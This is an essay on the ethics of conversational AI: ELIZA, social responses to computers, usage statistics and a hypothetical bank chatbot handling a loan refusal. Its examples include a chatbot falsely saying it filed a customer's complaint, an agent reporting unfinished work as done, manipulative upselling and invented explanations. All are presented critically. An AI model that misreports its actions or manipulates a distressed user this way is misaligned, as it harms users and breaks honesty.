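# Conversational AI and the ethics of direct contact with people

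## What a conversational system is and why people respond to it socially

A conversational system, or chatbot, is software that exchanges messages with a person in natural language, by text or speech. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose examples. Others answer a bank's telephone line, tutor schoolchildren or play the part of a friend. Much of AI ethics developed around systems that don't converse, such as software that scores loan applicants or decides the order of a news feed. Chatbots raise the same questions of fairness, accuracy and accountability, but they also address a person directly. That person may form a false idea of what the chatbot is, confide in it, come to need it, or change their mind because of it. The ethics of conversational AI is largely about these possibilities.

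### How a reply comes about

The core of a present-day chatbot is a large language model, a neural network that developers train to continue text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred of these steps.

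Each time a user sends a message, the operator's software assembles a much longer document and passes it to the model. The document opens with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. In it, the company running the service sets a name, a tone, subjects to avoid and sometimes a whole personality. If the product has a memory, the software next adds notes saved from earlier conversations, such as that the user has two children or is training for a marathon. Both sides of the conversation so far come next, followed by the new message. Many systems can also add the results of a web search or a calculation. The model then writes a continuation of the document, the software may check it against a filter, and the user reads it as a reply.

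The network does not change between turns, so any apparent familiarity with a user comes from text that the software supplies again. When a chatbot asks about a user's sick mother a week after the user mentioned her, the software has found a line about her and added it to the text the network reads. Hidden instructions can also change the chatbot's character, so the same network can serve as a brisk clerk in one app and a doting girlfriend in another.

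A network trained only to continue text is poor at conversation. It may follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers therefore train it further on human approval. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one, and a second network learns from their choices to give every reply a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a reply that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring replies. Much of a chatbot's pleasant manner comes from this stage, because raters respond to courtesy, confidence, sympathy and agreement (called sycophancy when excessive) as well as to content.

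### What speech adds

In the older design for spoken systems, a recogniser turns the user's speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The text leaves out the user's tone, so the model receives "I'm fine" as the same two words even if the user is crying. In newer designs, a single model takes in and produces sound, so a sigh or a raised voice can affect the answer.

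A voice system also has to manage turn-taking. A text user ends a turn by pressing a key, but voice software has to estimate from silence, pitch and wording whether the speaker has finished or is only searching for a word. In ordinary conversation, the gap between speakers averages around a fifth of a second. A system that waits much longer feels slow, and one that waits less cuts people off. Most voice products now also let the user interrupt.

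The company also chooses the voice's apparent age, sex and accent, and the synthesiser can add pauses, breaths and laughs. Software doesn't need to breathe, so the breaths are there only for their effect on the listener. A drawn-out "hmm" covers the delay while the model computes, but to the listener it sounds like thought.

### The imitation game and ELIZA

None of this machinery explains why people respond to its output as they would to a person. The question is older than the technology. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its first form, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who puts questions to both and gets typed answers. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked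 what would happen if a machine took the man's part: would the interrogator go wrong as often as before? The machine's task is therefore to pass for a human being in open-ended typed conversation, against someone who is actively trying to find it out. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the right party after five minutes. (Recent language models have passed some versions of the test.)

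Turing did not discuss much how little a machine might need to seem human when nobody is trying to expose it. This became clear with ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first program designed explicitly for interactions with humans. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist (one who follows the approach of Carl Rogers and mostly repeats the patient's own words).

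*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scans a sentence for a keyword, matches the sentence to a template, and puts the leftover words into a stock phrase. If a user types "I am tired of waiting", the program changes "I am" to "you are", finds a template of the form "you are" plus anything, and puts the remainder into one of the phrases stored for that template, such as HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN TIRED OF WAITING. The rule doesn't depend on what the remainder means, so "I am a teapot" can produce HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN A TEAPOT. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints something like PLEASE GO ON or reuses a fragment it stored earlier. A user who once wrote "My sister moved away" and later types "Trains run late" may therefore read EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER MOVED AWAY, which looks a lot like a listener making a connection. The largest keyword dictionary anyone had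 tried at the time held about fifty entries.

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In Weizenbaum's analysis, the apparent understanding comes from the speaker, who credits the partner with background knowledge and insight and keeps defending that impression as long as the replies can be reconciled with it. This is still one of the best explanations of why a chatbot seems to understand. It doesn't require users to be foolish, because people credit each other with understanding in the same way all the time and are usually right.

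The ELIZA effect, named after Weizenbaum's program, is the tendency to see far more understanding in a computer's words than the program can have. In a well-known anecdote, Weizenbaum's secretary knew what the program was and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By then some psychiatrists and scientists were hoping for automated therapy, which Weizenbaum found obscene. He spent much of his later life arguing that there are tasks people should not give to computers at all.

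Weizenbaum had already expressed some of this alarm in *ELIZA*, ten years before the book. He reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that the program was not human. He also observed how easily a machine creates the illusion that it understands, and so perhaps that its judgement deserves belief, and added, "A certain danger lurks there." He acknowledged that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and he wanted a successor that would reveal it instead.

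"Delusional" is probably too strong, though. The evidence is a handful of stories with no comparison group, and they could be explained in other ways. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", noticed that many users avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense. They were helping to keep the illusion going, so they probably knew it was one. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has said that the secretary story always struck her as arrogant, because her father saw the secretary as stupid when he could have seen that she needed somewhere to put her feelings.

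### Social rules for machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people respond socially to computers, in a research programme known by the title of their 1994 paper, *Computers Are Social Actors*. They took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the findings still held. One experiment tested politeness. People tend to rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks for the rating. Participants took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance, some on the same computer and others on a different one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it higher ratings. They were experienced computer users, and when asked afterwards they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. In another experiment, participants judged a computer with a female voice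 to be a better teacher about love and relationships than one with a male voice, although both gave the same lesson.

These people were probably not thinking of the programmer. In a 2000 study, S. Shyam Sundar and Nass told some participants that they were dealing with a programmer and others that they were dealing with the computer itself. The two groups responded differently, whereas they should have responded alike if everyone had the programmer in mind. Nass and Youngme Moon concluded, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), that the behaviour is a habit and involves no belief about the machine. A few cues, such as words, a voice or a role normally filled by a person, set off a social routine before the person considers whether it applies. If that is right, telling people that they are talking to a machine corrects a belief but may not change the habit.

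The finding may not hold as fully today. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer politely. She suggested that the effect may occur only with technology that is still new to people. If so, politeness towards chatbots may fade as well. But the desktop computer in that experiment offered few of the cues that a modern chatbot offers in every sentence, so the failed replication is weak evidence about machines that talk fluently.

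Habit also leaves something out, because people differ, and the same person treats the same machine differently on different days. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to account for this in *On Seeing Human* (2007), with a theory of when people anthropomorphise, that is, ascribe human properties such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It has three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** What people know best is what it is like to be human, so they start from there when they reason about an unfamiliar thing and correct the picture afterwards, if they have the knowledge and take the trouble. The more humanlike the thing, the more readily this starting point comes to mind.
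- **Effectance motivation.** People want to predict and control what is around them, and "it wants to annoy me" is at least a theory of why a device misbehaves. In later work by the same group, people whose computers went wrong more often also ascribed more of a mind to them.
- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and when they lack it they look for it in more places. Epley and colleagues found in 2008 that lonelier people ascribed more mental life to gadgets.

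A chatbot scores high on all three factors. It uses language, which until recently only humans did, its workings are opaque, and it is available at any hour. The third factor matters most for ethics because it implies that people who lack human company will respond most strongly. A designer who tests a product only on colleagues with enough company will therefore underestimate the effect.

Designers control the first factor much more than the other two, through what the literature calls anthropomorphic cues. These are interface features that invite people to ascribe human properties to the system. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists first-person pronouns, the phrases "I think", "I understand" and "I feel", personas, emojis, names, voices and avatars. Cues can be present without users ascribing human properties to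 the system, and users can ascribe them without cues. By this definition, ELIZA already had cues in 1966, when it printed I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED.

Humanlike cues have a smaller measured effect than the stories about ELIZA might suggest. Ferrario and colleagues report a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based agents, which found that these cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, including rapport and trust. The size of the effect varied with the type of cue and the structure of the conversation. In some settings, the cues can instead make people uneasy, make angry customers angrier, or frustrate experienced users. The average does not show whether the cues affect a few people strongly, as Epley's account would predict.

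### How many people, and for what

OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February 2026.

The share of use that is personal depends heavily on what one counts. The largest source is OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages, with data up to mid-2025. According to Gizmodo, the study found that use outside work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73%. Most of that use concerns everyday matters. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (such as drafting a text or planning) and 11% as expressing, which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts relationships and personal reflection at just 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play at another 0.4%.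 At 2.5 billion messages a day, however, 1.9% is over 47 million. An earlier article in *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it drew on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people write about what is remarkable.

A wider definition gives a higher figure. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic took a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified around 6% of these as conversations in which people wanted guidance on their own lives. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Relationship advice therefore made up less than 1% of the filtered conversations.

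Surveys, which count people, give a very different impression.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT data | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude data | Conversations seeking personal guidance | about 6% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular users in the UK who use these tools for personal and emotional support | 31% |
| UK AI Security Institute | People in the UK who used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |

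The third figure is from Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK*, which gives talking through problems and asking for help with decisions as examples of such support. The fourth is from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and is based on a survey of about 2,000 people. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* adds that 5% used companion chatbots, which are built to act as a friend or romantic partner.

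The figures are compatible because one measures the share of messages and the survey measures the share of people. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes all year and turns to it for comfort once, after a funeral, adds almost nothing to the first figure but counts fully in the second. Emotional use is therefore a fairly common experience even though it makes up a small share of messages. Most of it seems to happen on general-purpose assistants not designed as confidants.

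## How talking with people differs from deciding about them

People deal with far more AI systems than they talk to. Four that do not converse are useful to compare with a chatbot: a credit score, a feed-ranking algorithm, a self-driving car, and a software agent that works in the background.

Credit-scoring software uses facts such as income, debts and past arrears to estimate how likely someone is to miss repayments, and the lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above a cut-off. A feed-ranking algorithm predicts how likely the user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each post it could show, and puts the posts with the highest predictions first. A self-driving car detects the objects around it, predicts where they will go, and steers and brakes to avoid them. A background agent carries out a task on somebody's computer systems, such as paying invoices or deleting old files,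 without talking to the people who are waiting for the money or need the files.

| | Chatbot | Credit score | Feed ranking | Self-driving car | Background agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How harm reaches the person | Mostly through what they believe and choose | Directly: no loan, or a dearer one | Mostly through what they see, believe and choose | Directly: injury | Directly: lost files, missing payments |
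| Whether they know it is affecting them | They know they are talking to something, but perhaps not what it is or what it is for | Often only after a refusal | Vaguely, and rarely which posts it left out | Passengers do, pedestrians may not | Often not |
| What they reveal | Anything they choose to say, often more than the task needs | Answers on a form, credit history | Clicks, pauses, viewing time | Position and movement | Whatever is in the files it can open |
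| Whether they can question or object | At once, though perhaps to something that can't change anything | Afterwards, to the lender | Barely: they can hide a post or change a setting | Not in time | Only through whoever runs it |
| Main norms | Honesty, respect | Fairness, accuracy, due process | Fairness to those who post, respect for users' choices | Safety | Permission, security, care |
| Fitting remedy | Correcting the false belief, changing how the system behaves | Correcting the data, human review, a new decision | User control, outside audits | Recall, compensation | Undoing the action, compensation |

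The most important difference is how harm happens. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death did not depend on anything the software had told her. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a painkiller, no harm occurs until someone believes it and swallows the tablets. The person therefore has a chance to prevent the harm, but the company can also excuse itself by pointing out that the user made the final choice.

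Harm from a conversation can also be harder to remedy than harm from a decision about someone. A lender can correct a record and run the score again, but nobody can rerun a conversation in the same way, because the user may already have acted on it or told the chatbot something they would rather have kept private.

### One loan refusal in two versions

Suppose that Nadia, a self-employed decorator in the European Union, asks her bank for €9,000 to replace her van. The bank's software estimates a 12% chance that she will fall behind on repayments within a year, and the bank refuses everyone above 8%. The estimate is too high because her credit file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with a similar name. In one version, Nadia sees only the word "declined" on a screen. In the other, a cheerful chatbot named Sunny gives her the news and offers to talk it through.

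Much of what is wrong is the same in both versions. The bank has relied on a false record, nobody there has looked at Nadia's case, and she has no van. If the scoring model also marks down her postcode, and so disadvantages one ethnic group more than others, it does so regardless of Sunny's manner. In both versions, someone needs to correct the record, read the application and decide again.

European law already lets people respond to some automated decisions about them. Under the EU's data protection law, a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can have a human intervene, express a point of view and contest the decision, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on a dispute over a German credit score. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* describes a similar right in the EU's new consumer credit directive. When a lender uses automated processing to assess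 someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation, give their side and request a review. France's rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026, according to Service-Public's *Consumer credit* (2025).

Sunny can make it look as if Nadia has already had all of this. It gives her an explanation, and when she says that the debt isn't hers, it replies that it understands how frustrating this must be and has taken her comments into account. But if Sunny can't change the score and no employee reads the transcript, she has had no hearing. If she had seen only "declined", she would know that nobody had listened to her and might write to the bank, but after talking to Sunny she may well let the matter drop. This is probably the most serious wrong the chatbot adds, because it makes the original wrong harder to put right.

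Sunny's explanation may be false, because the language model that writes it is separate from the scoring software. Unless the bank gives the model the actual factors behind the score, it will produce a plausible reason instead, such as irregular income. Nadia might then spend six months reorganising how she invoices her customers while the false debt stays on her file. A printed letter can also give a false reason, but Sunny can keep making up answers to her follow-up questions.

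Nadia may also say more than she meant to. Sunny asks how she is coping, and she mentions that her marriage is ending and that she was off work with depression last winter. The application form had no questions about either, but the bank now has a written record of both. While she is still upset, Sunny offers her a smaller loan at a much higher interest rate. When she asks what the rate means, Sunny tells her not to worry, because numbers are tricky for lots of people.

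The chatbot could also be better than the silent score, which gives Nadia no chance to ask questions or get a mistake corrected. If the chatbot has access to the real factors, she can ask which debt it means, see the other woman's address and find the mistake in two minutes. The chatbot could then pass her to an employee with the power to correct the mistake.

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes, and the results are discouraging even where no chatbot is involved. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions by an algorithm, three of which were wrong. One group read a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Three other groups read about the factors it had weighed,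 and one of these also saw its exact rule. The group with the list judged 82% of the decisions correctly, against 75% for the group that saw the rule. When the algorithm refused credit after ignoring an income of £280,000, 51% of the list group challenged the decision, compared with about 31% of the rule group. Yet all three groups with fuller explanations were more confident than the list group in their ability to challenge a wrong decision.

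Nadia's kind of mistake was the exception, because more than 90% of every group noticed when the algorithm had used a debt that did not appear in the applicant's own profile. So seeing the record itself would probably help her most, with or without a conversation about it.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested chatbots that explain a model's advice. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some got the advice with no explanation. Others could explore the model's reasons on a dashboard of charts, through one of two scripted chats, or in a free conversation powered by GPT-4. When participants had been right at first and the model was wrong, those given no explanation kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those using the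 dashboard and 11% for those using the GPT-4 chat. The GPT-4 group also had the poorest grasp of which facts the model relied on. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand how something works much better than they do.

These participants were judging other people's applications, so the experiment is more relevant to a loan officer using a chatbot than to a refused customer. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their preregistered design, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The pattern is still informative. The larger drop, from 57% to 29%, came with the dashboard, and the conversation made an existing problem worse.

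The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the score and the chatbot. It classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, and its rules for them apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine kept its earlier date of 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In December 2026 the bank therefore has to make clear to Nadia that Sunny is a machine, but the high-risk rules for the score behind the refusal do not apply for another year.

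### Why it is not enough to judge outputs

Sunny's remark about numbers contains no slur, false statement or dangerous advice. Developers commonly test whether a model's outputs are helpful, honest and harmless, and the remark could pass all three tests. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) argue that this way of testing misses much of what can go wrong.

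Their argument starts from a distinction in the philosophy of language. A sentence has a meaning that any competent speaker can work out, but an utterance is a speaker's use of a sentence on a particular occasion, and its meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, and when. One of their examples is a message from a fitness app, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" The words are friendly, but they read like mockery to someone who has spent the day in a hospital bed.

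Alberts and colleagues argue that the way a user feels treated by a system "carries its own moral weight", whether or not the system can intend offence. This is a stronger claim than that the tests need more context, so that raters who see the hospital bed as well as the message will mark it down. They rely on the finding that people apply social rules to machines, and they describe a spectrum. Any artefact can embody its designers' assumptions about people, as an app that colour-blind people can't use does. An interactive system also seems to act on purpose. A system that says "I", takes the role of a friend or therapist, or starts conversations on its own comes closest to being a social actor. People will expect it to behave like one, so its designers should meet the standards that people set for each other.

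Alberts and colleagues divide the harms of interaction into three classes:

- Some interactions harm the user directly. The harm can be overt, as with name-calling, or covert, as with insincere praise, help that nobody asked for, or a change of subject just after the user has said something painful. Sunny's remark about numbers is covert condescension.
- Some interactions harm the user by influencing what they do. A chatbot may mislead them, for example by telling them that a toxic plant is edible, or manipulate them, for example by asking "Why are you ignoring me?" so that they feel guilty. Nadia's six months of pointless invoicing come from being misled.
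- Some interactions do harm collectively, over the course of a relationship. Suppose Nadia explains on Monday that the debt isn't hers, and on Thursday Sunny asks how she plans to pay it off. One such lapse is a nuisance. After the fifth she may reasonably feel that nothing she says counts.

Alberts and colleagues then argue that treating someone well involves respect. They mean the recognition that everyone is due simply as a person, rather than admiration for someone's merits, and they trace this idea partly to Immanuel Kant's principle that people are never merely means to an end. They also draw on complaints from disabled adults that others treat them as children by using a baby voice, praising trivial achievements or rushing in to help. Their third source is the psychological theory that everyone needs to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

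The result is a set of duties to affirm the user's autonomy, competence and self-worth. To affirm autonomy, a system should not manipulate people, act on their behalf without permission, or draw conclusions about them from demographic facts. To affirm competence, it should explain what bears on the user's choices and give extra help only when the user asks. To affirm self-worth, it should, among other things, apologise only if it can show the regret in its later behaviour. By that rule, Sunny may not apologise for the mix-up while the false debt stays on file.

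The duties are sensible, but the support for them is uneven. The psychological evidence comes largely from clinics, schools and other places where people deal with people. It shows that condescension from a doctor does harm, but this may not be true of condescension from software, which most users know has no opinion of them. Feeling well treated is also a poor guide on its own. A customer who enjoys Sunny's flattery and is led by it into an expensive loan feels respected but has been cheated, while another may feel insulted by a polite and correct refusal. The duty not to manipulate covers the flattered customer only because it doesn't depend on how the customer feels.

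Researchers also disagree about who is being disrespectful. The philosopher Dina Babushkina holds that a robot can be disrespectful only by revealing the attitudes of the people behind it. Alberts and colleagues reply that this fits scripted machines better than language models, whose output designers can't fully control. Designers can't fully control any single sentence, but a bank that uses a language model to talk to thousands of refused applicants can predict that some replies will be patronising, even if it can't predict which. If the bank doesn't check, the lack of regard is its own, and Babushkina's view still seems to hold.

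Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, dispute the premise that people treat these machines as social actors. They studied recordings of households with an Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers to the name Alexa. At one family dinner, a mother asks the others how to tell Alexa that she has bought some of the things on her shopping list. The device detects its name and reads out the list. People laugh, and the father suggests a command that might work. In Reeves and Porcheron's account, the family are managing an awkward device within their own conversation, not mindlessly treating it as a guest at the table. This is a useful corrective to laboratory studies, but it may apply less to someone alone with a fluent chatbot. People who treat a machine as a machine can also still find it rude. In earlier work by Alberts, participants found self-checkouts rude when the machines shamed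 them in front of other shoppers, although they knew that no offence was necessarily intended.

### What the French committee singled out

In 2019 the French prime minister asked for an inquiry into the ethics of digital technology, including chatbots. The task went to the National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN), whose members unanimously adopted *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* on 15 September 2021. This was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most chatbots still followed scripts.

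The committee says that language sets chatbots apart from other AI. Human speakers can answer for what they say, but a chatbot can neither take nor bear responsibility for its words. A credit-scoring system can't either, but nobody expects it to, whereas a fluent sentence in the first person sounds as if somebody is responsible for it.

Several of the committee's other concerns follow from this. The committee holds that telling users what a chatbot is weakens their anthropomorphism but does not remove it. It also worries about chatbots influencing users. In its example, a chatbot that won't order a fast-food meal because its user has exercised too little could either claim that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical advice. The committee accepts that the purpose matters, but considers manipulation morally problematic however useful it is. It also observes that some people reveal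 things to a chatbot more easily than to a human, partly because they expect no judgement. The opinion covers bias and discrimination too, but chatbots share these problems with other systems that learn from data.

CNPEN accepts that medical chatbots may work better because patients respond to them as they would to a nurse, and it asks for limits that suit each use rather than an end to all human touches. Its first recommendation is that manufacturers restrict how far they personify a chatbot, so that users don't come to see it as morally responsible. If a chatbot is meant partly to influence behaviour, the manufacturer should tell users so and get consent that they can withdraw. The committee adds that a public body may prefer not to name its chatbot, to stress its impartiality. The same reasoning would apply to a bank's refusals. A nameless service that lists the factors in the decision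 and gives a number for reaching an employee would lack Sunny's charm, but Nadia would be less likely to mistake it for someone on her side.

### Manipulation without conversation

These dangers may not be specific to conversation, since feeds also affect people's beliefs and feelings. In *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014), Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described how Facebook altered the feeds of about 689,000 users for a week without telling them. Some saw fewer cheerful posts from their friends, and others saw fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote slightly gloomier posts. The effect was tiny, but it occurred without a machine talking to any of the users.

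Ordinary buttons can influence people's choices much more. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a dubious data protection plan. About 11% accepted when they had a plain choice between accepting and declining. About 26% accepted when the page made accepting the easy option, and about 42% accepted when they had to click through several more screens to refuse.

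So manipulation is not peculiar to chatbots, and feeds in particular spoil any neat division. A feed resembles a chatbot in that its harms mostly pass through what people believe and choose. It resembles a credit score in that it works unseen and can't answer questions. But there are still two things that it doesn't do. It makes no claims of its own, since other people wrote the posts, and it doesn't respond to a particular person's reasons. If Nadia turns down the expensive loan because she hates owing money, a pre-ticked box has nothing further to offer. Sunny can reply that a small loan, promptly repaid, is the quickest way to repair her credit record. That is an argument aimed at her own objection, and it may be false. (How much more persuasive such replies are than a one-way message is a question for experiments.)

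Alberts and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that menus and buttons are sometimes more respectful because people can see their options and don't have to consider someone else's apparent feelings. Luguri and Strahilevitz's figures suggest that menus are safer only if their designers are honest.

### Systems that both talk and act

The contrast between talking with people and deciding about them may also be going out of date. Many chatbots can now book, buy, file and delete, and many background agents can stop to ask a question. In personal finance, most use still seems to be conversational. The FCA's *AI consumer research* found that 16% of UK consumers use AI to help with their finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare, and seldom to hand over a decision. But an AI that both talks and acts can mislead people about what it has done. Alberts and colleagues, who wrote with agents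 in mind, give the example of an agent that says it has completed a task when it hasn't.

Suppose Sunny tells Nadia that it has sent her complaint to the review team, but it hasn't, and the deadline passes. Nadia would have sent the complaint herself if she had heard nothing from the bank, or if Sunny had been unable to send it and had told her so. She was harmed because Sunny both failed to send the complaint and told her that it had.

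For this reason, it works better to classify each harm separately than to sort whole products into those that talk and those that decide. The test is whether the harm would still have happened if the person had never read or heard the system's words. The refusal would still have happened, so the norms for it are fairness and due process. The expensive loan would not have, because Nadia signed up for it during a conversation, so the questions are whether Sunny was honest and whether it took advantage of her distress. The missed deadline calls for both sets of norms, because the bank owed her a working complaints procedure and a true account of what had happened to her complaint.

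The difference is therefore one of kind or degree depending on whether we compare acts, systems or effects. Telling people things and doing things to them are different kinds of act. A lie or a patronising remark has to be addressed to someone, so a score that stays inside the bank's computers can't contain either. Systems differ only in degree, since most now do some of both. Many of the effects on people also differ in degree. In He and colleagues' experiment, charts weakened people's judgement, and the chatbot weakened it further.

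A bank that puts a chatbot in front of its scoring system therefore takes on the duties of conversation as well as those of lending, and doing well at one doesn't make up for failing at the other. Even if the debt had been Nadia's and the refusal had been correct, Sunny's false report about her complaint would still have wronged her.

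## Whether a chatbot can lie, promise or vouch for what it says

Most people would say Sunny lied when it told Nadia that it had sent her complaint, because it hadn't. A lie is usually defined as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe, so if a chatbot can't assert anything, it can't lie. People also couldn't take its word for anything, because that requires a speaker who can answer for what is said. It therefore helps to know what kind of act a chatbot's sentence is, if it is an act at all, before asking whether chatbots deceive people or deserve their trust.

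An assertion is a speech act (something done by speaking) that presents a claim as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. If a museum attendant tells you that the museum opens at nine but it doesn't open until ten, you can complain to the attendant, who owes you at least a correction. Testimony means learning something by taking a speaker's word for it. It lets you pass some of the responsibility to the speaker. If your friends ask why you brought them so early, you can say that the attendant told you it opened at nine.

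People can say a sentence without asserting it. When they quote, recite or act a part, they don't present the words as their own claim, as *Assertion and Belief* (2026) points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the surface properties by which we recognise an assertion, such as grammatical form, from the deep properties that make it one. Chatbots routinely produce sentences with the surface properties, but philosophers disagree about the deep ones even for human speakers. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, sorts their theories into four families, which define assertion by its norms, effects, causes or commitments. Chatbots clearly assert if producing beliefs in hearers is enough, but it is much less clear that they do if a speaker has to take on a commitment.

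### "The museum opens at nine"

Suppose a chatbot tells a tourist when a museum opens. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to treat this answer as an assertion. First, being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and it is much of the reason people use one. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. We complain if one invents a museum for a tourist but not if it invents one for a short story, and this makes sense only if the answer to the tourist presents something as fact. Third, if the tourist objects that the museum's website lists a different time, the chatbot can defend, explain or withdraw its answer, much as a museum attendant would.

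Many philosophers reply that asserting something requires beliefs, intentions, an understanding of the words and some grasp of what the hearer knows. Williams and Bayne think that current models may have each of these to some degree. The harder objection is about answerability. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if the people it deals with can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. As Williams and Bayne present the argument, hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do notice how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings adjusts the model accordingly. But losing credibility can't be bad for something that has no interests, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have any.

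Their example is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

Butlin and Viebahn are probably right that nobody can punish a chatbot. It is less clear that a speaker must be punishable to make an assertion. A swindler about to leave the country under a false name has no reputation to lose there, but he can still lie. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being that disgrace can hurt. The argument then depends on whether a machine has interests, and there is no settled test for that.

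Anyone who denies that chatbots assert still has to explain how the tourist learns when the museum opens. One explanation is that the chatbot is playing a role. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds start from the fact that a language model continues text. If the text so far describes a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, the model continues it with what such a character would say. The character may have beliefs, but the model behind it has none in the literal sense. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has "thought of" an object. It need not have chosen one. If the user makes it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. (A system that keeps hidden notes could write an object down first.)

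The idea of role-play also offers a way to distinguish three kinds of falsehood without claiming to know what a chatbot believes or intends. If a chatbot is making up the museum's opening time, asking again will produce a range of different times. If the museum changed its hours after the chatbot's training data ends, the chatbot will keep giving the same outdated time, like a person who is honestly mistaken. A chatbot playing a deceiver may also be consistent with any one person, but it has to change its story to suit what each victim knows. In Shanahan and colleagues' example, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age, so it has to mislead them about different things. An investigator can detect this by playing each buyer in turn.

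This is a useful way to describe chatbots, but it doesn't settle what users can hold anyone to. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss models that developers have not yet trained further on human or AI feedback, and they say it is unclear how such training affects their account. Also, unlike a theatre audience, which knows it is watching a play, the tourist is using the chatbot to plan a morning. The researchers acknowledge this problem in more serious cases, saying that someone tricked into sending real money would find little comfort in hearing that the chatbot was only playing a role.

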